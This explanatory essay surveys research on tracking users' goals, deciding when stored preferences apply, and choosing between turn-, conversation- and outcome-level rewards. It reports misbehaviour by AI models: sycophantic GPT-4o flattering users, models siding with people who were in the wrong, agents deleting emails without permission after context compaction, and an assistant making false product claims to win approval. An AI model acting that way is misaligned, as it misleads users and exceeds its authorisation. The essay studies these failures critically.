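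The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single or replaced rule and 40% when rules accumulated. Some of the average decline may have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation became too long for a model. Still, the recovery after each replacement suggests that models follow recent instructions best. That helps a user who has just changed her mind, but it makes models less likely to follow a request for hints that the student made at the start and never withdrew.

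### Simulated users with goals of their own

Developers often train and test assistants with simulated users, which must also keep track of their goals. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated customer accepts a refund in store credit although her instructions rule it out. An assistant trained on that conversation could learn that offering store credit works.

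Their remedy, user goal state tracking, splits the simulated user's instructions into parts and updates the status of each part after every turn. Tasks and requirements are marked incomplete, complete or attempted, where "attempted" means the user tried but the assistant or the booking system prevented completion. Preferences, personal details and rules of behaviour are marked as aligned or misaligned with what the user has done so far.

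The simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested failed on 10 to 40% of these parts. Showing a simulator its current state before each message improved its average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training it on the resulting conversations and then rewarding it for good statuses raised the improvement to as much as 14.1 points.

A badly designed state can be worse than no state. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulated users 500 long sets of booking instructions with fallback options. One large model followed 72.6% of them correctly with no tracking. When it kept a structured record of which options it had tried and which were left, this fell to 35.0%, because the record didn't include whether the last attempt had succeeded. In half the runs, the simulated user booked a taxi and then kept asking for other cars.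 When the model also had to record outcomes and reason about its next step, it followed 93.2% of the instruction sets. The same method lowered a smaller model's score from 25.2% to 16.8%.

These methods make simulated users follow their instructions more faithfully, which helps when testing whether an assistant can complete a booking. But real people depart from their goals. If a simulated student has the rule "ask for hints, never solutions" but types "just give me the code, I'm tired", Mehri and colleagues' tracker marks the rule as misaligned for the rest of the conversation. Training simulated users to avoid such lapses would remove behaviour that a reward model could learn from to tell a momentary preference from a lasting goal. To keep that behaviour, developers would have to write lapses into the simulated user's instructions and record when they end.

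### Scoring replies against a tracked state

With a tracked state, a reward model can check whether each reply meets every active requirement and avoids the withdrawn ones. Varshney and Yadav's programs labelled all their pairs this way, without human annotators or a judge model. Unlike an ordinary preference label, this check also identifies the requirement that the losing reply failed.

If the tracker keeps probabilities, the reward can reflect its uncertainty. Thomson and Young score an action by averaging its value over the belief state. For a reply $y$, this gives

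$$R(y)=\sum_g b(g)\,r(y,g),$$

where $r(y,g)$ is the score that the reply would deserve if the goal were $g$. Suppose a list of expensive restaurants scores 1 if the caller wants one and 0 if she doesn't, while a mixed list scores 0.7 either way. At a belief of 0.53 in "expensive", the mixed list wins. At 0.78, the expensive list wins. The assumed rate of change has therefore decided which reply the assistant learns to give.

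An explicit edit can cause larger errors because it records no uncertainty. If the tracker records "just give me the code" as a replacement for "hints instead of solutions", every later hint counts as a return to the old goal, and training will push the assistant away from hints until the exam. The benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers write the edits first and generate the conversation from them. In a real conversation, a person or a model has to infer the edits, and any mistake becomes part of the reward.

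A tracked state also favours wants that are easy to check. A program can check whether a reply is in Spanish, and a judge model can probably detect whether it gives away the solution, but neither can determine from one reply whether it will help the student pass her exam. Even if she put "pass the exam" at the top of the list, it would not affect a reward that counted only checkable items.

The largest omission in a goal tracker is whether the user endorses what she asked for. The tracker records her request and whether she has since withdrawn it, so the entry "finished code" is the same whether she would stand by the request the next morning or regret it. If she never mentioned this in the conversation, better tracking can't recover it.

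## Deciding when a preference applies

The evening after the student asks for hints on practice exercises, she wants a short Python script to rename her holiday photos. She hasn't withdrawn her request for hints, and a goal tracker would correctly list it as active, but it doesn't apply here because renaming the photos isn't a practice exercise. An assistant that gave her a hint about string methods instead of the script would be remembering her preference but applying it too broadly.

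Users like replies less when the model applies too many stored preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared replies that drew on memories about the user with replies that didn't. Users preferred the reply with memories in 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt told the model to personalise cautiously, 38.7% with an ordinary prompt, and 34.6% with a prompt that encouraged heavy personalisation. With that last prompt, they preferred the reply without memories 49.3% of the time.

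### A test for instructions that last

Within one session, a preference's scope depends largely on whether the instruction still applies after the task it came with. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words". Its system uses a small classifier to decide whether each message contains a lasting instruction, and adds those that do to every later prompt, whatever the topic.

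Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, use a more explicit test. They study "side constraints", instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force for later relevant replies. They use a language model to check each user message for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model stores only the clear cases.

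The student's request for Spanish easily passes the test. "Just give me the code, I'm tired" fails, so a request made on one tired evening doesn't become a lasting rule. Her request for hints is harder to judge, because she wouldn't want hints about the ingredients if she asked for a pancake recipe several turns later. A literal reading of the test would therefore discard the request, even though it should apply again at the next exercise. The test doesn't separate how long an instruction lasts from how many topics it covers, and her request for hints lasts for weeks but covers only one topic.

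Developers could ask whether a preference applies to the next similar task as well as to an unrelated one. The request for Spanish applies to both, the request for hints applies only to the next exercise, and the request for code probably applies to neither.

### What summaries leave out

Instructions can also disappear when a conversation gets too long for the model, because many systems then replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, compaction shortened conversations of about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to several hundred. The summaries tended to keep the task but lose the conditions the user had attached to it.

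In one experiment, a user asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. No agent deleted anything before compaction, which replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. Afterwards, a scripted user told the agent to keep going, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them, compared with 28 of the other 75. Restating the instruction after compaction cut the total from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explained most of the unauthorized deletions, but not all. The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so these rates are less precise than they look.

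On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints that the researchers inserted into long conversations. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, with results from 7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation, but the other six methods, including one that keeps only the last five turns, averaged 6%.

Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive summarisation by stating its scope. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use conversations, adding "For the rest of this session" raised retention from 9 to 19% under one summarising prompt and from 24 to 36% under another. Calling the instruction an important constraint worked slightly better, and doing both added almost nothing. Even a perfectly worded request is more likely to be lost than kept.

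Storing the constraints separately worked much better. A 9-billion-parameter model applied the persistence test to each user message and listed the constraints, and the system added this list after the summary. The list contained 90 to 95% of the constraints. Compliance, measured by a choice between two responses, rose from about 54% to 93–96%, where guessing would score 50%. Telling the summariser to preserve such constraints raised retention in ordinary chat to at most 38%.

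These figures probably overstate how well the test works on real requests. The inserted constraints all opened with "For the rest of this session", which left the model little to infer. Retention also counts only the constraints the model caught, so a list that stored every passing request would score just as well. The list also only grows, so if the student later said English was fine again, the request for Spanish would stay on it unless a tracker for revised and withdrawn requirements removed it.

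A simpler approach is to limit each memory to a project. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, participants tended to prefer memory tied to a project over memory about them personally. A project for the exam could store the student's request for hints without applying it to her photo script. But limiting memory to projects couldn't help when a preference changes within the same kind of task.

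### When the situation changes

In *Beyond Static Profiles*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, S2Pref, to test models on situational preferences. Each of its 10,000 simulated users has five preferences that hold everywhere and five that depend on the situation, such as choosing adventurous outings with friends and safe ones with family. The users never state these preferences outright, so a model has to infer them from dialogues of 8 to 15 turns.

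In one of the benchmark's three tasks, the request makes the situation clear, and the model should follow the matching preference without violating the ones that hold everywhere. Five large models averaged between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5. Another task measures how much dialogue a model needs to identify both halves of a situational preference. The large models needed six or seven turns on average, and two small ones needed eight or more.

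In the remaining task, the request is deliberately vague. The user might ask for a weekend plan without mentioning who is coming. A reply gets 5 points for asking, 4 for stating an assumption and following it, and 3 for following one of the two preferences without comment. The best model, GLM-4.6, asked in 12% of cases when it had only the relevant history and in 7% when the history covered all five situational preferences. The other large models asked in less than 4% of cases, and all five models usually picked one preference without comment.

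GLM-4.6 also wrote the preferences and dialogues and, in its reasoning mode, graded the replies, so its lead over the other models may be partly an artefact. Gao and colleagues had a second model regrade 1,000 replies, and the two graders were within one point of each other about 90% of the time. That is weak reassurance, because the scores for asking and assuming differ by only one point. The low rate of asking is harder to dismiss because it holds for every model. Asking isn't always worth the interruption, but the models also rarely stated their assumptions, which would have let the user correct them.

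### Relevant but not applicable

A model may also know the situation and still apply a preference that doesn't fit it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 matched pairs. The two cases in each pair share the same user preference and request but differ in situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who likes painfully hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. In one version she is eating alone, and in the other she is sharing her bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

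When eight models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations in a pair right 24 to 66% of the time, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. When they wrote their own answers, they got both right only 4 to 18% of the time, and they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that suggested the urn coffee, but when writing freely it told the user to skip the urn and walk to a different shop.

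Lu and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on five of the models with the stored preference removed. The models still chose the spicy dish, or its equivalent, about 30 percentage points more often in situations where it fitted than in situations where it didn't. With the preference available, the gap was 54 to 58 points. So more than half of that gap could come from common sense about which reply suits which situation, without any decision about the user's preference.

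The scores for written answers may be too harsh. A pair fails if the answer makes even partial use of the preference where it shouldn't apply. A milder dish with chilli oil on the side might suit both diners at the noodle place, but the grader could count suggesting it as partial use. The grader was another language model, and nobody checked its verdicts on written answers against human judgments.

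Still, strict grading can't entirely explain the models' strong tendency to overuse preferences. A plausible cause is that many memory systems retrieve stored preferences by their relevance to the request. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference 99.4% of the time, which is reasonable because taste in food is always relevant to what to order. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found that models paid more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's current question, even after allowing for length, although attention alone doesn't prove that the memories caused the errors.

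Asking a model separately whether the preference should apply, as well as whether it was relevant, worked much better. The model answered yes in 88% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25% of those where it didn't. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its answers directly, its average scores for using the preference were 78 out of 100 where it fitted and 67 where it didn't. Telling the models in the prompt that a true preference may not apply raised Astra's success rate from 18% to 27% and GLM-5.3's from 6% to 10%. The other three models' rates changed by less than 3 points, and two of them fell. Deciding whether a preference applies in a separate step before writing the reply may therefore work better, though Lu and colleagues haven't tested whether models would follow that decision.

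### Inferring the context before scoring the reply

Reward models can also infer the context first and then score each reply given that context, as Pitis, Xiao and colleagues proposed in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). Ordinary training averages over hidden contexts, as it did with the student's tired and rested sessions. This approach makes the context an explicit input that a developer can check.

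It also shows where an error comes from. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference between two replies' scores in the actual context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it. If the model guesses that the context is $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|}_{\text{scoring error}} \;+\; \underbrace{|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|}_{\text{context error}}.$$

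Suppose the student is rested, so a hint is worth 1.0 more to her than finished code. The model estimates this difference as 0.8 for a rested student and −1.1 for a tired one. If it wrongly classifies her as tired, its total error is 2.1, of which 0.2 is scoring error and 1.9 is context error. Improving the scorer wouldn't help. If the estimate for a tired student were exactly right, at −1.2, the total error would rise to 2.2, because the model would still be treating her as tired and the correct value for a tired student is further from 1.0.

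To trace a real error, a developer can give the model the correct context and see how much of the error remains. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on assistants. Each of its 756 test cases has eight earlier sessions and a new request. In one case, a researcher wants classical methods emphasised when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher reveals these preferences only through feedback on drafts, and the new request names the collaborator but not the preference.

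Kim and colleagues broke each preference into parts and compared these with what each model inferred. None of the ten models, which date from 2023 to early 2025, recovered more than 65% of the true parts, and less than half of what each model inferred was correct. The researchers then had the models write replies under three conditions. The table gives five of the models' average scores, out of 10, for how well their replies satisfied the true preference.

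| Model | All eight earlier sessions | Only sessions with the same context and preference | The true preference itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

With the full history, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.8 points below a perfect score. Removing the irrelevant sessions recovered 1.4 points, and stating the preference recovered another 1.0. The model lost the remaining 0.4 because it failed to write a suitable reply. So its biggest difficulty was working out which past sessions applied. The researchers also inspected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences and found that in 86% of them, the model had applied a preference from another context to the current one.

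Most models did best when the user's preference had changed over time, even though models have trouble with outdated preferences. The order of the sessions probably explains this, because the sessions with the current preference came late in the history and models relied most on recent sessions. A model that simply followed the latest session would do well when the user changed their mind, but badly when the user switched collaborators.

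Newer memory systems still have trouble finding the right preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether an assistant chooses the kind of interaction a user wants at work and in private life, such as how often to make contact unprompted. Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for models without memory and only 59.2% for a better memory condition. In one case, all four memory stores contained a user's objection to being contacted at work, but the assistant received it from only one.

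### Do reward models use the context they receive?

Knowing the context helps only if the reward model uses it. Pitis and colleagues built pairs of contexts that reverse which of two replies is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay cites vitamins and history if it is for a nutrition class, and covers sales if it is for a business competition. Without the context, models could do no better than chance. Given a description of the scenario, an ordinary reward model picked the better reply 75% of the time, and 96% of the time after training on such pairs. On another group's dataset, the gain was smaller, from 68% to 79%.

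The ordinary models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues instructed them to score bad replies higher than good ones, then compared their choices with people's votes. One model agreed with 77% of the votes without the instruction and 72% with it. Even the specially trained model agreed with 52%, when it should have reversed most of its choices.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. This improved accuracy, but the best setting stayed more than 25% below a model that used the relevant information perfectly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that placing a user's past comparisons in the prompt often doesn't teach a reward model what that user prefers. The paper instead adjusts the model on those comparisons at the time of use.

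A more specific context makes replies easier to score but is harder to infer. The note "this user prefers reply A" would make scoring trivial, but inferring it would be as hard as the original problem. In tests with five invented users, Pitis and colleagues' model predicted 53% of choices with no profile, 76% with a general profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with the true profile. But a single profile can't distinguish the student's exercises from her photos. For her, a useful context would be something like "practising for the exam", which is specific enough to decide between a hint and code but general enough to cover many prompts.

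A model trained on feedback without any context can learn to apply it in the wrong situations. *RLVF* (2024) trained models on feedback that should apply only in some contexts, and with existing methods the models followed it in other contexts too. The paper's own method also trains on prompts where the feedback shouldn't change the reply. This greatly reduced the problem, though the models followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

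### Scope is less tidy than the benchmarks

Language models generated nearly all the users in these tests, along with their preferences. Gao and colleagues chose to give every simulated user exactly five situational preferences, so their dataset can't show how common such preferences are among real people, or whether real people switch as cleanly as the simulated users do. Harry and Feng's simulated Reddit users, for instance, reproduced little of the real users' variation between situations.

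The contexts are also too simple. S2Pref gives each situational preference two opposite versions, a simplification that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If someone is adventurous with friends and cautious with family, S2Pref doesn't define what they prefer on a trip with both. Each CUPID session has exactly one factor that matters, and the user's request names it, whereas real requests often involve several factors and mention none of them.

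Even people find it harder to judge whether a preference applies when they have to choose a reply. Lu and colleagues had two annotators check 200 pairs, about half of them edited since the main experiment. The annotators agreed in 99% of situations on whether the preference applied, but picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62%. In 35 of the 200 situations where the preference shouldn't have applied, at least one annotator didn't reject the reply that followed it. Some of these cases came from 16 pairs whose edits had reversed the intended answer, but the rest suggest that following a preference where it doesn't quite fit is sometimes acceptable.

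Reward-model data should preserve uncertainty about whether a preference applies. Suppose a student who asked for hints on her exercises later wants help writing a small quiz program for her friends. The program is useful practice, but it isn't an exercise. Ten people judge whether her request for hints covers it, and six choose a hint while four choose finished code. If the developers keep only the majority choice, training will push the hint's score as far above the code's as it can. If they keep all ten choices, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(6/4)$, or about 0.4 points, which is small enough that anything else she says about the program could change which response scores higher.

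## Rewarding a reply, a conversation or a later outcome

Suppose the assistant correctly infers that the student's request for hints applies to tonight's exercise. Its developers still have to decide when to judge the reply. They could use her opinion of the reply right after she reads it, her opinion of the whole session, or her exam result. The same reply can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

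### Three places to attach the reward

A turn-level reward gives each reply its own score. If $x_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and $y_t$ is the reply, the reward is

$$R_{\text{turn}} = r(x_t, y_t).$$

Ordinary reward models work this way, and so does a thumbs-up button under a reply. A conversation-level reward gives one score to a whole conversation $\tau$. Developers can learn it from comparisons between complete conversations, using the Bradley-Terry formula again:

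$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\big(R_{\text{conv}}(\tau^+)-R_{\text{conv}}(\tau^-)\big).$$

An outcome-level reward depends on what happens after the conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define it in essentially this form:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,u(s_t,a_t).$$

The conversation ends at time $k$. At time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the user's action, and $u$ is the value to her of taking that action in that state. The discount $\gamma$ gives later consequences less weight, and $N$ has to be large enough for the consequences to occur. For the student, $k$ is tonight and $N$ is at least three weeks.

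Suppose that at turn seven she would score finished code at 1.2 and a hint at 0. If she gets the code, she thanks the assistant and ends the conversation. If she gets the hint, she grumbles and gives the next reply 0.4, then solves the exercise and gives the last reply 2.0. Suppose also that one hint raises her chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points.

| What the reward measures | Finished code | Hint | Which wins |
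|---|---|---|---|
| The reply at turn seven | 1.2 | 0 | Code |
| The rest of the conversation, averaging the reply scores | 1.2 | 0.8 | Code |
| The rest of the conversation, adding the reply scores | 1.2 | 2.4 | Hint |
| Her chance of passing the exam | 70.0% | 70.1% | Hint |

The two middle rows combine the same ratings in different ways. Adding the ratings favours long conversations, which brings back the problem with rewarding engagement, while averaging them favours short conversations that end pleasantly. A person who reads the whole conversation and gives it a single score doesn't need either formula, but has to make the same trade-off by judgment.

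The exam is closest to her lasting goal and by far the hardest to learn from. A developer would need more than three million students in each group to detect the effect of that one hint on pass rates. If one group did sixty exercises with hints and the other did them with finished code, the gap would be six percentage points, and about 850 students in each group would usually be enough to detect it. The problem of working out which of many earlier replies deserves credit for a later result is called credit assignment, and it limits every method that uses results from beyond the next message.

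### Training on approval in the moment

Approval is much easier to collect, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave it more influence over ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

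According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept this sycophancy in check. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.5. If approval is added with weight $w$, the honest reply has the higher total reward as long as $w$ is below 0.8. Above 0.8, training favors the flattering reply, even though both replies score the same on each signal as before.

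The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's account includes no test that removed only the thumbs data.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on these measures, so the trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction,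 but it didn't explain how it would measure that.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured approval separately from its effects. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

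Two experiments followed. In one, 804 people read about an invented conflict and then read an AI reply that either took the person's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Invented conflict | Their own conflict |
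|---|---|---|
| How far the person was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues again found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to put things right.

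The difference in rated quality is fairly small. Its margin of error suggests that a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation in the second experiment would outscore a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one about 59% of the time. But even a small difference can affect reinforcement learning. A reward model that fitted those odds would score the sycophantic conversation about 0.4 points higher, and training would push the model toward sycophancy whenever the choice came up.

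Participants in the second experiment gave their ratings after all eight rounds, so they were closer to judging the whole conversation than a single reply, but their ratings still favoured sycophancy. Waiting until the end of a conversation to ask for a rating doesn't help if the user has learned nothing by then that would change her mind.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of approval. No one had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do but didn't check whether they later apologised.

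### How users rated disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals all that, so a language model rated each conversation for its potential to have these effects. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and apparently sent the messages word for word.

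Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

This comparison doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering parts. Such conversations are concentrated in topics like relationships and health, where people may rate an assistant more warmly whatever it does. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may want to defer to an assistant. They found more direct evidence about training by testing a preference model on invented prompts. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave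 a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower.

The student's finished code would probably not count as disempowering. Under the disempowerment study's definition, losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it or act on her values. So that study and the sycophancy experiments apply to her case only by analogy, as evidence that approval can rise while something else the user cares about suffers.

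### Comparing whole conversations

Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had already proposed looking beyond the single reply. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani and colleagues at Google trained models on preferences between two complete conversations. Their method searches for a way of conversing that no alternative would beat more than half the time, and it doesn't need a score for each reply. In simulated lessons where one language model taught another, it did better than methods that compared single replies. A judge comparing two of the student's evenings would see both that the hint annoyed her and that she solved the exercise.

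Comparisons of that kind are scarce. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on them can take a whole conversation as input but has mainly learned to score the last reply.

To fill the gap, they generated 31,000 pairs of simulated conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same opening, but in one, a hidden change to the instructions made the assistant's reply worse at every turn. They then used reward models to pick the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations to be better when the reward model had been trained with the extra pairs than when it had been trained without them. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also generated the training pairs and simulated the user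 in the test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

These pairs also couldn't teach a reward model to handle a case like the student's evening, because the worse conversation in each pair is worse at every turn by design. That evening, the hint is the less welcome reply at turn seven but leads to the better conversation.

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers rate dialogues that mixed text and images, scoring both single turns and whole conversations. Models trained on one kind of rating could partly predict the other, and they predicted turn ratings from conversation ratings better than the reverse. Chen and colleagues think this is because overall preferences are more stable, while judgments of one turn depend more on its context. That explanation would fit the distinction between lasting goals and momentary preferences. But AI agents had generated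 the conversations, and the raters had no goals of their own at stake, so the result is about how people assess quality.

On this material, AI judges' agreement with people was about 60% for single turns and markedly lower for whole conversations. When models from early 2025 had to pick the better of two options, they averaged between 50 and 55% on both turns and conversations, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who wants an AI judge to score long conversations should first check its scores against people's.

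### Crediting one reply with what follows

Even a perfect score for a conversation doesn't identify the reply that earned it. One answer is to score each reply by the conversation it is likely to lead to:

$$Q(x_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{conv}}(\tau)\mid x_t,y_t\big].$$

*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), uses simulation to estimate how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, a language model plays the user for a few more turns. The method scores the resulting conversations on whether they achieved the user's task, how much text they took and how well the assistant engaged the user, then averages the scores. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

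The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated user behaves. In the student's case, finished code is worth 1.2 for the rest of the conversation, and a hint is worth 2.4 if she goes on to solve the exercise. Assuming the hint is worth nothing if she gives up, it is worth more than the code on average if the simulated student perseveres 60% of the time (1.44), but less if she perseveres 40% of the time (0.96). The training therefore depends on a guess about how a tired person behaves, and Harry and Feng's comparison with real Reddit users suggests that simulated people are far too steady to be a good guide.

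Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, avoid simulated users during training by learning $Q$ from recorded conversations. A company deploys its assistant for a while and records how each conversation turns out. For every reply in the record, it works out the reward that followed:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}.$$

It then trains an ordinary reward model to predict $G_t$ from the conversation and the reply, uses that model to train the assistant one reply at a time, and deploys the new version to collect more data. The paper proves that if the new assistant does at least as well as the old one on the true $Q$ in every situation, it also does at least as well over whole conversations. So developers can keep their single-reply training tools and change only what the reward model predicts.

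Jiang and colleagues tested the method in six negotiation games between language models, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. They compared it with the same kind of training using a separate reward for each turn. The average return rose from 0.58 to 0.70 when the negotiators divided a pool of items and from 0.55 to 0.65 when they negotiated five issues in an alliance. It hardly changed when they haggled over one price (0.54 to 0.55) or shared out camping supplies (0.46 to 0.45). The advantage of looking ahead varied considerably, even among games of the same general type.

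The games were also short. With the researchers' discount of 0.9 per turn, a result twenty turns away counts for 12% of its value, and one two hundred turns away counts for almost nothing. The student's exam could easily be that far off. A discount closer to one would give the exam more weight, but each $G_t$ would then include the effects of everything else she did in the meantime. The record must also contain the replies that developers want to evaluate. If the old assistant always gave her code at night, developers can't learn from the data what happens after a hint.

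### Judging after the consequences

Both methods take the final score as given. The sycophancy experiments suggest that it may be wrong if the user gives it before she knows how things turned out. Liang and colleagues trace the problem to prediction. When someone rates advice on the spot, her rating depends on what she expects to happen next, and the advice itself can change that expectation. They distinguish two values of a conversation:

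$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U\mid s],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\,[U\mid s].$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $w$ is what a separate simulation predicts. A shopping assistant can raise the foresight value by falsely telling a customer that a television has the resolution she needs. This can't raise the hindsight value, because the simulation never receives the assistant's claims.

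Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In training, a language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations either immediately or after learning about the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained in one of these two ways. Each person had a requirement to meet and could learn the products' features only by asking. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

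| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product available divided by the price paid. The first row is the most useful for developers. A company that surveyed its customers straight after each conversation would have found the two assistants equally good, though customers of one were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing.

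The shopping task makes it unusually easy to judge a reply in hindsight. The researchers assigned each customer one requirement, and a buyer could learn within minutes whether the product met it. The harm also came from false claims, while the finished code the student asks for may contain none. At ten o'clock she may know exactly how getting the code will affect her preparation and want it anyway, for the reasons economists give to explain why people plan one thing and then do another. Correcting her beliefs then wouldn't change what she wants, and a hindsight rating would differ only because she gave it on another day, when she no longer faced the effort.

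Her exam is also harder to simulate than a purchase. A vivid simulation might show her stuck on a question about loops because she took the code tonight, which would greatly exaggerate the effect of one reply. A realistic one would show the same result with the code as with the hint 999 times out of 1,000, so the rater would learn almost nothing from it. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to mislead anyone, which seems right. But if she always does worse in the simulated exams after getting finished code, the assistant will still learn to withhold it too often. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with several stages will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

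### Learning most things from quick feedback

Developers can use ratings of single replies to reduce how much they must learn from slower feedback on whole conversations or later results. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) split the learning between two levels in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*. The fast level learns from the plentiful ratings of single replies and produces a small family of assistants, for example with different balances between helpfulness and caution. The slow level uses the slower feedback to learn only which assistant to use for each user.

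The slow level is a contextual bandit, a system that picks an action for each situation and learns from the reward that follows. From $n$ recorded cases, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,R_i.$$

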